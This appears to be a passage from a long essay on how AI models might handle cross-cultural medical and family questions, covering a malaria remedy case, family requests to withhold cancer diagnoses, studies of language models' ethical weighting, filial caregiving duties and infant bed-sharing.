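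A universalist assistant would tell him to get a test today, give him the recipe, and say plainly that the tea doesn't reliably cure malaria.

An assistant that follows community norms would probably start with the tea and treat it as ordinary. What it says next depends on which Nigerian it is modelled on. A pharmacist in Lagos would send him for a test, as Nigeria's own malaria guidelines recommend, but a herbalist who regards bitter leaf as the cure might not. Defenders of this view say the assistant should answer as a well-informed member of the community would. Here, being well-informed has to include knowing what the parasite does, because he could die if the assistant respects the remedy without that knowledge.

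On the individualist view, the assistant should give the same warning with the recipe, because he can't make a real choice about a risk he hasn't heard of. The advice differs if he says he doesn't want a test. The assistant can ask why, and help if the reason is money or distance. If he has understood and still says no, it should stop arguing and tell him which signs mean he must go to hospital at once: confusion, fits, trouble breathing, repeated vomiting, yellow eyes or very dark urine. A pluralist would count the warning among the limits that everyone shares and let him decide about the tea.

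So all four can agree on nearly the same reply, as long as the community's norms include what its own health workers know. The reply should first say that two days of fever in Lagos could be malaria and that he should get tested today, at a clinic or a pharmacy that offers the test, even if the tea helps. It should then list the danger signs in one line, give the recipe without mockery, and ask whether he is taking any other medicine. If he already has malaria tablets, it should tell him to finish the course however well he feels, and to mention the tea to whoever supplied them.

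The order of the reply matters more than its tone, because he may read only the first two lines before making the tea. Refusing to give the recipe would do little to protect him, since he can get it from a neighbour, who may not mention the test. If the fever were his child's, the assistant should press much harder. But he is an adult asking about his own body, so once he knows the danger, it is up to him whether to drink the tea.

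## Whether the patient or the family decides

The man in Lagos can choose to drink the tea because he is the one with the fever. But when an illness is grave, doctors in many countries speak first to the relatives, who decide what the patient is told and sometimes which treatment she has. Relatives do this even for parents who can decide for themselves.

### Four groups in Los Angeles

For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers shared the participants' backgrounds, and all the Korean and Mexican Americans chose to speak their native language. The questions described a patient with an incurable cancer that had spread.

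| Group | Doctor should tell the patient it is cancer | Doctor should tell the patient she will probably die | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family, so the groups disagreed about whether to tell the patient too. 57% of the Korean Americans and 45% of the Mexican Americans wanted the family to make decisions about life support. Ethnicity remained the strongest factor after the researchers accounted for schooling and income.

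They also measured acculturation, or how far people had adopted the language, media and social circles of English-speaking Americans. Among the more acculturated Mexican Americans, 83% thought the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, compared with 60% of the less acculturated. But they were no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support (36% and 42%, a difference that could be due to chance). Wanting the truth and wanting to make the decision may be separate wishes, so an assistant shouldn't infer one from the other.

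Two thirds of the Korean Americans had lived in the United States for more than ten years, but all had low acculturation scores. Even so, 47% wanted the doctor to tell the patient. An assistant that treated a Korean name as a request not to tell the patient would have gone against their wishes. Only 25% of the Korean Americans over 80 favoured telling the patient, compared with 52% of the younger ones.

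In *Preferences for disclosure of information about serious illness*, Berkman and Ko (2009) surveyed older Korean immigrants in New York. Most thought doctors should tell patients if they have cancer and if they are likely to die of it. The survey was small and in another city, so it can't show that opinion had changed since 1995.

### Patients and relatives give different answers

The Los Angeles questions were about "a patient", and people may answer differently when they imagine being the patient themselves. Jiang and colleagues (2007) surveyed 382 cancer patients and 482 relatives in China. For early cancer, 90.8% of the patients and 69.9% of the relatives thought the patient should know. For terminal cancer, the figures were 60.5% and 34.4%. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Influencing the Attitudes of Chinese Cancer Patients and Their Families*, matched 266 patients with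 266 family members and also found the patients keener to know.

*Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that 89.6% of Chinese patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while 50% of relatives chose to conceal it. The figure for relatives is rough, with a confidence interval from 33% to 67%.

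The difference may depend more on a person's role than on culture. Li, Walker and Nie (2025), in *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*, interviewed 36 patients, family carers and health professionals in Tianjin and Beijing in 2018. Most considered it better for the family to control the information when they thought as carers, but most wanted to be told when they imagined being the patient. They explained that they personally were strong enough to take bad news. One relative admitted that the family had never discussed the matter with the patient, so it was hard to know what she wanted, and silence had seemed safer.

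If the same people hold both views, an assistant that asks only carers about a community's norms will learn the view they hold as carers. The son in Case B is speaking as a carer. The assistant could ask him whether he would want to know the result if the scan were his, although his mother may well want something different.

These surveys probably overstate how many patients want the truth, because researchers can't easily question people who don't know they have cancer. Li and colleagues could interview only patients who already knew, which leaves out those who didn't know and were content not to. Patients may also want to know their diagnosis but not their prognosis. Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, surveyed people in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, between 2019 and 2021. In the patient group, 84% thought patients should learn their diagnosis,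 but only 36% thought they should hear a poor prognosis, and 43% agreed that a doctor should withhold information if a relative asks. This group seems to include relatives as well as patients, so we can't tell from these figures how the views of the two differ.

Practice has changed greatly in some places. Blackhall and colleagues cite surveys in which 90% of American doctors did not tell patients they had cancer in 1961, while 97% had a policy of telling them in 1979. In China, doctors' opinions seem to have moved further than their practice. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing in which 70.5% favoured telling patients directly, but 72.1% left the decision to the family. Concealment also persists outside Asia. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2024 review, notes that earlier research found a declining preference for concealment, yet about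 22.5% of the patients in the review had not been told their diagnosis.

### The law in China and Britain

Article 1219 of China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires medical staff to explain the patient's condition and treatment to the patient. For surgery and other special treatment, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and get the patient's clear consent. If explaining this to the patient is impossible or "inappropriate", they must explain it to close relatives and get the relatives' consent. The Code gives the patient clearer priority than a 1998 law did, which required doctors to inform "patients or their family members". China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of China* (2020) has an English text of the Code.

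However, the article doesn't define "inappropriate". A doctor who thinks an anxious woman would be devastated to learn she has cancer can use the exception, which passes the power to consent to her relatives. Li and colleagues cite Chinese studies in which families signed between 49% and 70% of consent forms. Those studies don't show how many patients had asked their families to sign.

The leading British case is Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to make babies large. Her obstetrician knew of a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth but didn't mention it, partly because she thought most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy suffered severe disabilities.

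The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. English and Scottish courts had previously relied largely on what doctors thought proper to tell patients.

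The court also allowed exceptions. A patient may decide not to hear about the risks, and a doctor may withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health. The clearest difference between the two laws is that the British exception only lets the doctor stay silent and gives relatives no power to consent for a competent adult. Neither law was written for a son who asks a chatbot for a translation at home, so an assistant can't settle Case B by looking up the country.

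### Protection as care

Families who conceal a diagnosis often believe that despair can hasten death. Mexican Americans in the Los Angeles study told Blackhall that a blunt prognosis would "make them die faster", according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Korean and Mexican Americans also thought a family should ease the burden on a sick person by sharing decisions or taking them over, whereas many of the Black and white participants didn't want to burden their families. A patient who expects her family to help with decisions may feel abandoned by a doctor who hands her the scan and asks what she would like to do.

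One patient told Li and colleagues about an uncle with suspected stomach cancer who had stopped eating and looked close to death. When a doctor in Tianjin said it was only gastritis, the uncle said he was hungry. This suggests that fear can stop someone from eating. It doesn't show that false reassurance would help a patient who has cancer, because the uncle's good news was true. Most of the professionals in the study said that bad news rarely hastens death or leads patients to refuse treatment.

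The study also includes a case in which concealment delayed treatment. A woman with leukaemia turned down a bone marrow transplant after each course of chemotherapy because her husband had told her that she just had "some problems". She found out what was wrong only after the fifth course, more than a year after her diagnosis, and then accepted the transplant. Li and colleagues cite studies in which nondisclosure was associated with shorter survival and no reduction in anxiety or depression. Families probably conceal more when the patient is older or sicker, which could explain some of the difference in survival.

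Concealment also tends to fail. In a 2021 survey cited in *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China*, 19.7% of Chinese patients had worked out their diagnosis without being told. Some patients then pretend not to know, to spare their relatives. *The sky on our shoulders*, a 2026 study of people caring for relatives with advanced lung cancer, describes the choice between telling and hiding as a lonely burden for carers as well. One carer kept the illness from the village because people there would think the family doomed, and the children still had to go to school. That worry is understandable, but it concerns the family's standing more than the patient's peace of mind.

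A family's decision may also be made by only one or two of its members. Hu and colleagues interviewed 41 relatives in Jiangsu, a prosperous Chinese province. In one family, the eldest uncle forbade anyone to tell the grandmother, the brother who paid most of the bills agreed, and everyone else followed. In another, a child who wanted to tell their mother gave way to their father. The patient has no say in any of these accounts, which is a problem for Fan's view that authority belongs to the family including the patient. Tse, Chong and Fok (2004) argue in *Breaking bad news* that Chinese ideas of autonomy and of avoiding harm don't justify nondisclosure in the first place.

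### The right not to know

Some patients do want to know little. One woman in Li and colleagues' study found talk of her illness unbearable during chemotherapy because it always turned to death. Another wanted to learn the truth "slowly, very slowly", and from her family, because hearing it from doctors would be like hearing a judge pronounce a death sentence.

A patient may choose to hear less, or to let somebody else decide. An article for cancer specialists on CancerNetwork calls this "voluntary diminished autonomy". A doctor who insists on telling such a patient everything overrides her choice. The Navajo objection to speaking of bad outcomes also supports letting patients hear less.

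The right not to know belongs to the patient. A son may be right when he says his mother has waived her right to the truth, but he can't waive it for her. If he could, his statement would justify withholding the truth whether she had asked not to be told or her children had decided that for her.

Doctors often suspect that a patient who defers to her family is giving in to pressure. In *Relational Autonomy or Undue Pressure?* (2008), the philosopher Anita Ho replies that illness makes people depend on others, and that many patients count their family's interests among their own. A woman who refuses an expensive treatment so that her grandson can stay at university may be expressing what she cares about most. Ho concludes that, unless there is abuse or neglect, clinicians should follow the patient's expressed wishes, including a wish to let her family decide.

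This works well once the patient has expressed a wish. It doesn't help relatives who want to keep her from ever being asked, and someone still has to judge what counts as abuse. A doctor can see whether a woman looks at her husband before each answer, but an assistant has only text, often typed by a relative. It can still ask whether the patient has had a chance to talk to anyone alone, and what would happen if she disagreed.

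### Offering truth

In *Offering Truth* (1993), Benjamin Freedman, a clinical ethicist in Montreal, proposed a way of handling families' requests. He thought doctors were wrong to ask only whether to tell the patient, because knowledge of an illness comes in degrees. A patient who knows that she is very ill may not want to know the name of the disease or her odds.

In his approach, the doctor listens to the family's reasons and explains that the staff won't force information on the patient, but won't lie to her either. The doctor then asks the patient what she understands about her illness, whether she has questions, and whether she would like to hear more herself or leave it to her family. The doctor tells her as much of the truth as she asks for, or talks to her son if she asks for that instead.

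Blackhall and colleagues recommended the same kind of question after their survey, and current guidance recommends it too. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, a paper on a fast-growing brain cancer, advises doctors to express respect for the family's values, refuse to lie to the patient, and ask the patient who should receive information. Many doctors need such a procedure. In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress* (2026), families' requests to withhold information were the source of moral conflict that physicians reported most often.

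Jiang's figures suggest why asking patients is better than following a fixed rule. Of 100 patients with terminal cancer, about 60 think terminal patients should be told. Doctors who always obey relatives who want the news withheld may fail most of those 60, while doctors who tell everyone force it on some of the other 40. Asking gives both groups a chance to get what they want.

The main weakness of asking the patient is that the question itself can reveal the result. Doctors can reduce this risk by asking every patient before the first test, when nobody knows the result. By the time the son in Case B uploads the report, it's too late for that. Asking also assumes that the decision is the patient's to hand over, which Fan disputes.

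### How models weigh autonomy

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tried to infer values from choices. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and put them to 25 American physicians once and to 12 models ten times each. They labelled how each option affects each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles: +1 if it promotes the principle, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it violates it. For each principle, Δ is the first option's label minus the second's. The model of choice is then:

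log-odds of choosing the first option = w(autonomy) × Δ(autonomy) + w(beneficence) × Δ(beneficence) + w(nonmaleficence) × Δ(nonmaleficence) + w(justice) × Δ(justice)

Suppose a man with pneumonia wants to go home. Discharging him promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and keeping him in hospital does the reverse, so Δ is +2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. For a doctor with weights of 0.9 and 0.4, the log-odds are 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, which gives a 73% chance of sending him home. Chandak and colleagues started from the actual choices, found the weights that best fitted them, and rescaled those weights to add up to 100%.

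Autonomy received 43.7% of the weight in the physicians' pooled choices and less in every model's: 31.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.1% for GPT-5.2. The weight was 12.0% for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026. Individual physicians' weights ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%. The exact weights are uncertain because the top-ranked principle changed for six of the 12 models when other physicians relabelled the options.

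The scale counts only the patient's own autonomy and has no separate entry for a family deciding together, so a low weight on autonomy doesn't mean that a model favours families. A model that deferred to relatives, following Fan's principle, could score the same as one that deferred to doctors' judgment.

The models also gave nearly the same answer every time, while the physicians often disagreed with each other. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A family that dislikes one doctor's approach can look for another doctor, but it will usually get the same advice if it asks the same chatbot again.

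Two other studies asked for yes-or-no answers. One, the Mayo Clinic study *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), compared ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 with five physicians on 44 autonomy cases. The models matched the physicians' majority answer in 27, 22 and 26 cases respectively, and in 39, 38 and 40 after the researchers reworked the prompts.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers refined the prompts on the same cases they used to measure the improvement. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old with a broken elbow to hospital, and Gemini at first approved surgery without her parents' consent. The reworded question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", which more or less tells the model what to look for.

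Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave 60 dilemmas to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pairs of models agreed 79.0% of the time overall and 75.8% on the 33 cases involving autonomy. At least one model disagreed with the others in 18 of those 33 cases. Much of the disagreement across the full set came from Llama-3-8B, a small older model that usually answered no. The study didn't define correct answers, so it measures agreement, not the quality of the advice.

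None of the three studies reports what models do when a relative asks them to hide a diagnosis from a competent patient, or whether the answer changes with the family's culture. All three used English. The scenarios in the October audit had a median length of 18 words, which leaves little room to describe a family, and the Mayo study's list of topics doesn't include requests for nondisclosure. Chandak and colleagues state the patient's or representative's wishes in each case, so their cases differ from Case B, where nobody knows what the mother wants.

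Other tests come close to filling the gap, but don't. In Jeripity Venkata's dilemma about doubting a doctor, the family wants obedience, but the patient is the one asking. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes a case in which a man with pancreatic cancer feels hopeful while his spouse waits outside. The model must choose between withholding some details and disclosing everything at once, with no option to ask him how much he wants to know.

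### The mother's scan report

The report in Case B says the mother *probably* has cancer. Doctors usually need a biopsy to be sure, and she will have to agree to it. Her hospital writes in English, so an interpreter may well say "cancer" to her at the next appointment. She would then learn on the same day that she may have cancer and that her son hid it. The assistant should point this out early and kindly, since he may not have thought about what would happen after the letter.

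The assistant should not write an incomplete translation that looks complete. The son's mother would rely on it when deciding about tests, and so might a pharmacist or a relative who reads only her language. The assistant can give the son a full translation for himself. It can't stop him from deleting the word afterwards, but it would not have made the false document for him.

It can also offer a short letter in gentle language, headed as a summary. The letter could truthfully say that the scan found a growth, that the doctors are worried about it and need more tests, and that she can ask her son or the doctor for the full report. Families in Hu and colleagues' study used softer words too, but some told the patient it was "just a lump" and asked the doctor to say the same, and the word "just" made the description falsely reassuring. If the son says that his mother has always refused to hear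 the word cancer, the summary suits her, and she can still see from the heading that there is more to know if he is wrong.

The assistant may help most with the conversations that follow. It could draft a message asking the hospital to find out how much his mother wants to know before anyone gives her the results, and to provide a professional interpreter so that he doesn't have to translate. It could also suggest that he ask her at home, "The report has come. Do you want to go through it together, or shall I talk to the doctors and tell you what you need to decide?" If she asks him to handle it, he will have her permission, which he doesn't have now.

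The four positions give these answers:

| Position | The son asks for a translation without the word | The mother later asks what the report says |
|---|---|---|
| One standard for everyone | Refuse to disguise the omission, and help him ask her | Tell her as much as she wants to know |
| The community's norms | Ask what the rest of the family thinks, and perhaps agree if they all want it | Bring in the family before answering |
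| The wishes of the person who asks | Ask what she wants first, because the illness is hers | Tell her, because she is now both user and patient |
| A range of views within limits | Explain the case for silence and the case for telling her, and refuse if the limits forbid deceiving others | Tell her, unless she prefers to leave it to her family |

Offering patients the truth is the best-supported approach, because relatives often misjudge what patients want and a patient who prefers not to know can still decline. However, a patient who dreads the news, and whose family would have kept it from her to the end, may guess it from the heading on a summary. Defenders of family authority can fairly count that as a harm.

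If she later uploads the English report herself and asks what it says, the assistant should ask whether she wants the details or only what she needs to do next. If she asks "Is it cancer?", she has shown that she wants to know. The assistant should tell her that the report says it probably is, that a scan can't show this for certain, and which test usually comes next. It could also ask whether she would like someone with her while she reads the rest.

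She may have only a version her son has altered. The assistant then couldn't know that a word was missing, and might reassure her in good faith. If she and her son share an account, it might remember his request. It shouldn't volunteer what he wrote or vouch for the translation. It should tell her that it can't confirm the translation is complete, and that she can ask the hospital for the original and for an interpreter.

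## Care between generations

The family in Case B has to decide what to tell a sick woman. If she becomes too frail to live alone, somebody will also have to cook for her, wash her and get up for her at night, and families disagree about who owes such care. The person who asks an assistant about it is usually the carer, and the parent or baby who needs it is not part of the conversation.

### Gratitude and obedience

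Filial piety, the duty of children to respect and support their parents, is central to Confucian ethics. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* (Bedford and Yeh, 2019) describes how its meaning changed. Confucius based it on affection and reciprocity, so grown children repay the care they received when they were small. From the Han dynasty, which began in 206 BCE, the emphasis shifted to obedience, and a father's authority over his household came to represent the emperor's authority over his subjects.

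In 2003, Yeh and Bedford developed these two ideas into the dual filial piety model. Reciprocal piety comes from gratitude and closeness. Authoritarian piety comes from a child's place in the family hierarchy, and means putting parents' wishes before one's own and protecting the family's line and reputation. A person can have both. For example, a daughter may bathe her father both because he once bathed her and because her aunts would be ashamed if a stranger did it.

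Gratitude to parents can be as strong outside Asia as within it. *Employers’ Perspectives of Caregiver-Friendly Workplace Policies for Caregiver-Employees* cites a study in which Asian Singaporeans and non-Asian Australians had almost the same average score for reciprocal piety, which is based on gratitude (34.4 and 34.2). Singaporeans scored higher for authoritarian piety (21.6 against 19.4), but scores varied far more within each country than between the two averages. An assistant therefore can't tell from a user's country which kind of duty they feel.

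### Belief and pressure

Research on how filial piety affects carers gives mixed results. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *The experiences of East Asian dementia caregivers in filial culture*, pooled three studies of 611 carers and found that those with stronger filial beliefs felt slightly less burdened (a correlation of −0.18). Differences in filial belief accounted for only about 3% of the variation in burden. They excluded a fourth study, of 98 Korean women, because its results differed too much from the rest. In that study, stronger filial beliefs went with more burden (+0.26), and including it would have moved the average towards zero.

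The dual model offers one explanation, because a single score for filial piety can mix gratitude with obedience. Bedford and Yeh link reciprocal piety to life satisfaction and authoritarian piety to anxiety and depression. In *Blessing or curse*, Zhang, Sun and Yan (2024) surveyed 601 Chinese adults caring for physically impaired parents. Carers with a heavier burden tended to report more gains from caring, such as personal growth, but this link was weaker among those with stronger authoritarian piety.

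Authoritarian filial piety isn't always bad for people, though. *The association between dual filial piety and life satisfaction* (Zheng, Xi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 21 studies of 11,775 people, who were not specifically carers, and found that both authoritarian and reciprocal piety were associated with higher life satisfaction.

A Spanish study separates carers' own belief in the duty from pressure by other people, two factors that matter more for advice. In *Obligation and negative consequences in primary caregivers of dependent older relatives*, del-Pino-Casado, López-Martínez and colleagues (2018) interviewed 400 carers in Andalusia and scored their anxiety and depression from 0 to 9.

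| Carer's own belief in the duty | Pressure from others | Carers | Anxiety | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 111 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Strong | Strong | 70 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Weak | Weak | 171 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Weak | Strong | 48 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Carers who believed in the duty and felt little pressure did best, while those who felt pressure without belief did worst. One item on the pressure scale was about whether family and acquaintances would disapprove if the carer moved the relative to a nursing home, which is the daughter's situation in Case C. However, the carers were interviewed only once, so depression may have made some of them feel more pressured.

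The Spanish researchers also suggest that belief protects carers from the distress of looking after someone with difficult behaviour. This holds better for carers who felt little pressure. Among those with both strong belief and strong pressure, the correlation between difficult behaviour and depression was 0.23, no lower than the 0.20 among carers with neither. Only the 0.20 was statistically significant, because that group was more than twice as large.

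An assistant should ask the daughter whether she agrees with what her relatives expect of her, and her answer may also help it judge how well she is coping.

### Who does the work

In a survey cited by *Psychological resilience and depressive symptoms among family caregivers of disabled people*, 44% of 561 carers in Zunyi, China, had depression. In northern Thailand, family carers whose older relative was depressed had four times the odds of taking sick leave, according to *Substantial Impact of Later-Life Depression Among Community Older Adults*. *Factors linked to informal caregiver burden in dementia* (Quintero‐Cardona, Tangarife and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 Latin American studies and found that burden was most closely linked to the patient's psychiatric symptoms and depression and to the carer's own depression. A carer who wants relief may therefore need a doctor to treat her father's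 agitation as much as she needs help looking after him.

Women make up about 80% of these carers in the Latin American studies, 84.5% in the Spanish one and two thirds in the Thai one. In Chinese families of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a daughter's main responsibility passed to her husband's parents when she married, so a son could fulfil his duty partly through his wife's work. When the brothers and aunts in Case C say that the father belongs at home with his children, the assistant should find out which of the children they mean.

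### Home or a care home

Relatives who oppose a care home often assume that parents do better with their families. Some Chinese evidence supports them. In *Living arrangements, health outcomes, and the buffering role of social capital*, Zheng and Ni (2025) analysed a survey of 9,669 older people. On a depression scale from 10 to 50, those in nursing homes scored 1.31 points higher than those living with family, after adjustment for age, disability and other differences. Frequent visits from children reduced the gap. The sample included only 312 nursing home residents, and families may choose a home because a parent is already depressed or difficult to look after.

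The quality of the care home matters too. *Health-related quality of life and related factors among elderly persons* (Su and Wang, 2019) surveyed 1,000 older people in Guangzhou and found that those in public institutions had lower physical and mental scores than those in private institutions or home care. *Home or foster home care versus institutional long-term care* (Young, Hall and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, concludes that there is too little good evidence to prefer any one model. Some studies linked community care to better quality of life, but it may also raise the risk of hospital admission.

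Moving a parent into a care home doesn't end the carer's work either. *Positive and negative outcomes of informal caregiving at home* (Metzelthin, Verbakel and colleagues, 2017) compared 5,197 pairs of carers and older people in the Netherlands. Carers gave 19.2 hours of help a week when the older person lived at home and 9.0 hours when the person lived in an institution, yet they felt almost equally burdened (42.2 and 40.1 out of 100). Carers' quality of life was slightly better when the person lived in an institution. The daughter should know that a care home might save her ten hours a week and still leave her worried and guilty.

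Some options fall between family care and a nursing home, such as day centres, paid help at home, and short stays in a care home while the family rests. *Home Healthcare in South Korea* reports that home and community services lower nursing home admissions, particularly among people with dementia or chronic illness. *A systematic review of different models of home and community care services* (Low, Yap and Brodaty, 2011) found the same effect in randomised trials of case management, in which a professional arranges and coordinates the help. But about half of family carers in the United States get no support, according to *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025), so an assistant shouldn't recommend a day centre without helping the user check whether one is available and what it costs.

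### Laws on supporting parents

Some countries enforce duties to parents by law. Singapore's Maintenance of Parents Act began as a bill that the law professor Walter Woon introduced in 1994. Opponents feared that a legal duty would replace the moral one, as IPS Commons' *Managing the Challenges of an Ageing Society* (2015) recounts. Under the Act, parents aged 60 or over who can't support themselves can claim a monthly allowance or a lump sum from their adult children. Officials first try conciliation, and a tribunal hears the case if that fails.

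Singapore has since changed the Act in two ways. Parents with a record of abandoning, abusing or neglecting their children now need the tribunal's permission to claim, according to the Ministry of Social and Family Development's *About Maintenance of Parents Act*. This change took effect in July 2024. Officials can also now find the children of destitute parents and invite them to conciliation, even if the parents haven't claimed. In *Speech by Mr Eric Chua*, Chua told Parliament that the law can't help a parent who refuses to start the process.

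India's Maintenance and Welfare of Parents and Senior Citizens Act of 2007 lets parents claim support through a tribunal. As passed, it capped payments at 10,000 rupees a month and allowed up to three months in prison for abandoning an older person. It also lets a tribunal cancel a gift of property if the recipient promised care in return and didn't provide it. The 2007 text placed the duty on sons, daughters and adult grandchildren but left out daughters-in-law, who in many households do most of the caregiving.

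China's law on the rights of the elderly covers contact as well as money. Since July 2013 it has required family members who live apart from an older person to visit or send greetings often. That month a court in Wuxi ordered a woman to visit her mother at least once every two months. The law also makes children responsible for the care of parents who can't look after themselves. Children who can't provide this care personally may entrust it to other people or an institution, following the parent's wishes.

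None of the three laws requires a daughter to nurse her father in her own home, and all three apply to sons as well as daughters. If the daughter in Case C is asking about the law, the assistant has to know her country and whether anyone has legal authority to decide where her father lives.

### Advice to set boundaries

A common complaint about assistants is that they tell people with family troubles to put themselves first. In Asia Times, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, about a family dispute. It told him to prioritize his own preferences and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries.

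Barkin then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Indonesian concepts. One was *malu*, which is often translated as shame but also means an awareness of one's place among other people. The models mentioned this social side when asked to define the word, but treated *malu* as a private feeling to manage when it came up in a scenario. The article gives no counts, and none of the tests it describes is about looking after a parent. Jeripity Venkata's audit includes a more relevant dilemma, about an eldest child offered a job abroad, but it has the same weaknesses as the rest of the audit.

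Advice to set limits is sometimes right. Carers who felt pressure without believing in the duty had the worst scores in the Spanish study, and Quintero-Cardona and colleagues say that strong norms of family duty often discourage Latin American carers from seeking help. But "set boundaries" could mean that the daughter tells her brothers she can no longer do every night, which many families would accept, or that she stops speaking to them and loses the people most likely to share the work.

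The advice also leaves out her father. Mishra and colleagues found that models already defer too readily to carers who want worse care for a parent, so a general instruction to favour the user could make this worse.

### Chatbots for carers

There is little research on how chatbots advise carers, and the most detailed comparison comes from the United States. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 85 questions from an American forum for dementia carers. The replies came from other carers, physicians, ChatGPT and CareGPT, a system based on GPT-4 that could look up carers' online discussions.

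The AI replies were about 150 to 180 words longer than the human ones. On an automatic measure of caring language, CareGPT scored about 0.81, physicians 0.45 and other carers 0.33. The measure detects phrases such as "I'm sorry you're going through this", but it doesn't measure whether anyone felt better. The other carers more often told their own stories and asked practical questions, such as whether the user had power of attorney over the patient's money. The AI systems mostly gave organised lists of advice.

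CareGPT's replies were hardly different from ChatGPT's, even though CareGPT could draw on carers' discussions. Giving an assistant a community's conversations may therefore not be enough to make it follow the community's norms as a member would. The instructions may have contributed to the similarity, since the researchers asked both systems for empathetic replies in the style of a consultation.

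Research from other cultures has barely started. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of assistants for East and Southeast Asia, includes a category on duties to parents and elders that covers money, living arrangements and care. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) cites a 2025 design study of conversational robots for dementia care in India. Developers still have almost no evidence on whether a chatbot's advice helps carers in Jakarta or Lima, or their parents.

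### Grandparents and the baby's bed

Grandparents also care for their grandchildren, and they and the parents may have learned different rules. Suppose a mother writes that her own mother looks after the baby at night and wants him to sleep in her bed. In many societies, babies normally sleep beside an adult. When Morelli and colleagues (1992) told Mayan mothers in Guatemala that some American babies sleep in a separate room, the mothers were shocked and felt sorry for the babies.

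Official advice on sharing a bed with a baby differs even between two rich English-speaking countries. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2022) recommends that babies sleep in their parents' room but on a separate surface, ideally for at least six months. It respects that many parents choose to share a bed but says it cannot support this under any circumstances. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (2021) tells health workers to explain to parents how to share a bed more safely. It strongly advises against sharing if the baby had a low birth weight, or if a parent smokes, has had two or more units of alcohol, or has taken drugs or medicine that causes drowsiness.

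Part of the disagreement over bed-sharing is factual. Carpenter and colleagues (2013) pooled five studies of sudden infant death, but had to estimate missing alcohol and drug data for some of them. For breastfed babies whose parents didn't smoke, drink or take drugs, they put the risk at about 8 deaths per 100,000 for babies who slept in their parents' room and 23 for those who slept in their parents' bed. Blair and colleagues (2014) analysed two English studies and found no significant increase in risk from sharing a bed, as opposed to a sofa, with an adult who hadn't smoked or drunk, though their estimate for babies under three months still suggested some added risk. Both teams found much greater danger when the adult had been drinking, and Blair and colleagues found a similar danger on sofas.

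More data could show which estimate is more accurate, but not whether closeness and easier breastfeeding are worth the extra 15 deaths per 100,000 babies that Carpenter and colleagues estimate. Data alone also couldn't settle how to advise parents. A flat prohibition on bed-sharing is simple, but an exhausted parent who obeys it may fall asleep with the baby on a sofa, which is far more dangerous than a bed.

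An assistant should give the same facts about risk in every language and allow for different views on closeness. It shouldn't describe bed-sharing as backward, or sleeping alone as cold. But the baby bears the risk and can't weigh it, so the assistant should object firmly if a grandmother who shares a bed with the baby smokes or takes sleeping pills. American guidance also lists bed-sharing with anyone other than a parent as an added risk.

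A cot next to the grandmother's bed would keep most of the closeness she wants. The mother can also explain that the advice has changed. Many grandparents raised their children when doctors recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, and campaigns against this began only in the early 1990s. The grandmother may accept the new advice more easily if nobody implies she was careless.

### The eldest daughter

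The daughter in Case C faces decisions about how much of her father's care to provide herself and where he will live. She has the strongest claim to decide how much care she provides, because that concerns her own time and health. Where her father lives affects him most, and her wishes alone can't settle it.

Although he can't reliably say what he wants, his views still count. Years ago he may have begged his children never to put him in a home, or told them not to give up their lives for him. He may now show that he enjoys company or panics in strange rooms. In a Taiwanese study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the older person's willingness to move was one thing that made carers' decisions hard. The daughter could take him to a day centre, or arrange a short stay if he tolerates that, and watch how he responds before she gives up his place at home.

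A universalist would say that an elderly father is entitled to be safe, clean and treated with respect wherever he lives, and that his children must ensure this, though they need not provide the care themselves. If he wanders at night, or whoever cares for him is too tired to lift him safely, keeping him at home may not meet that duty.

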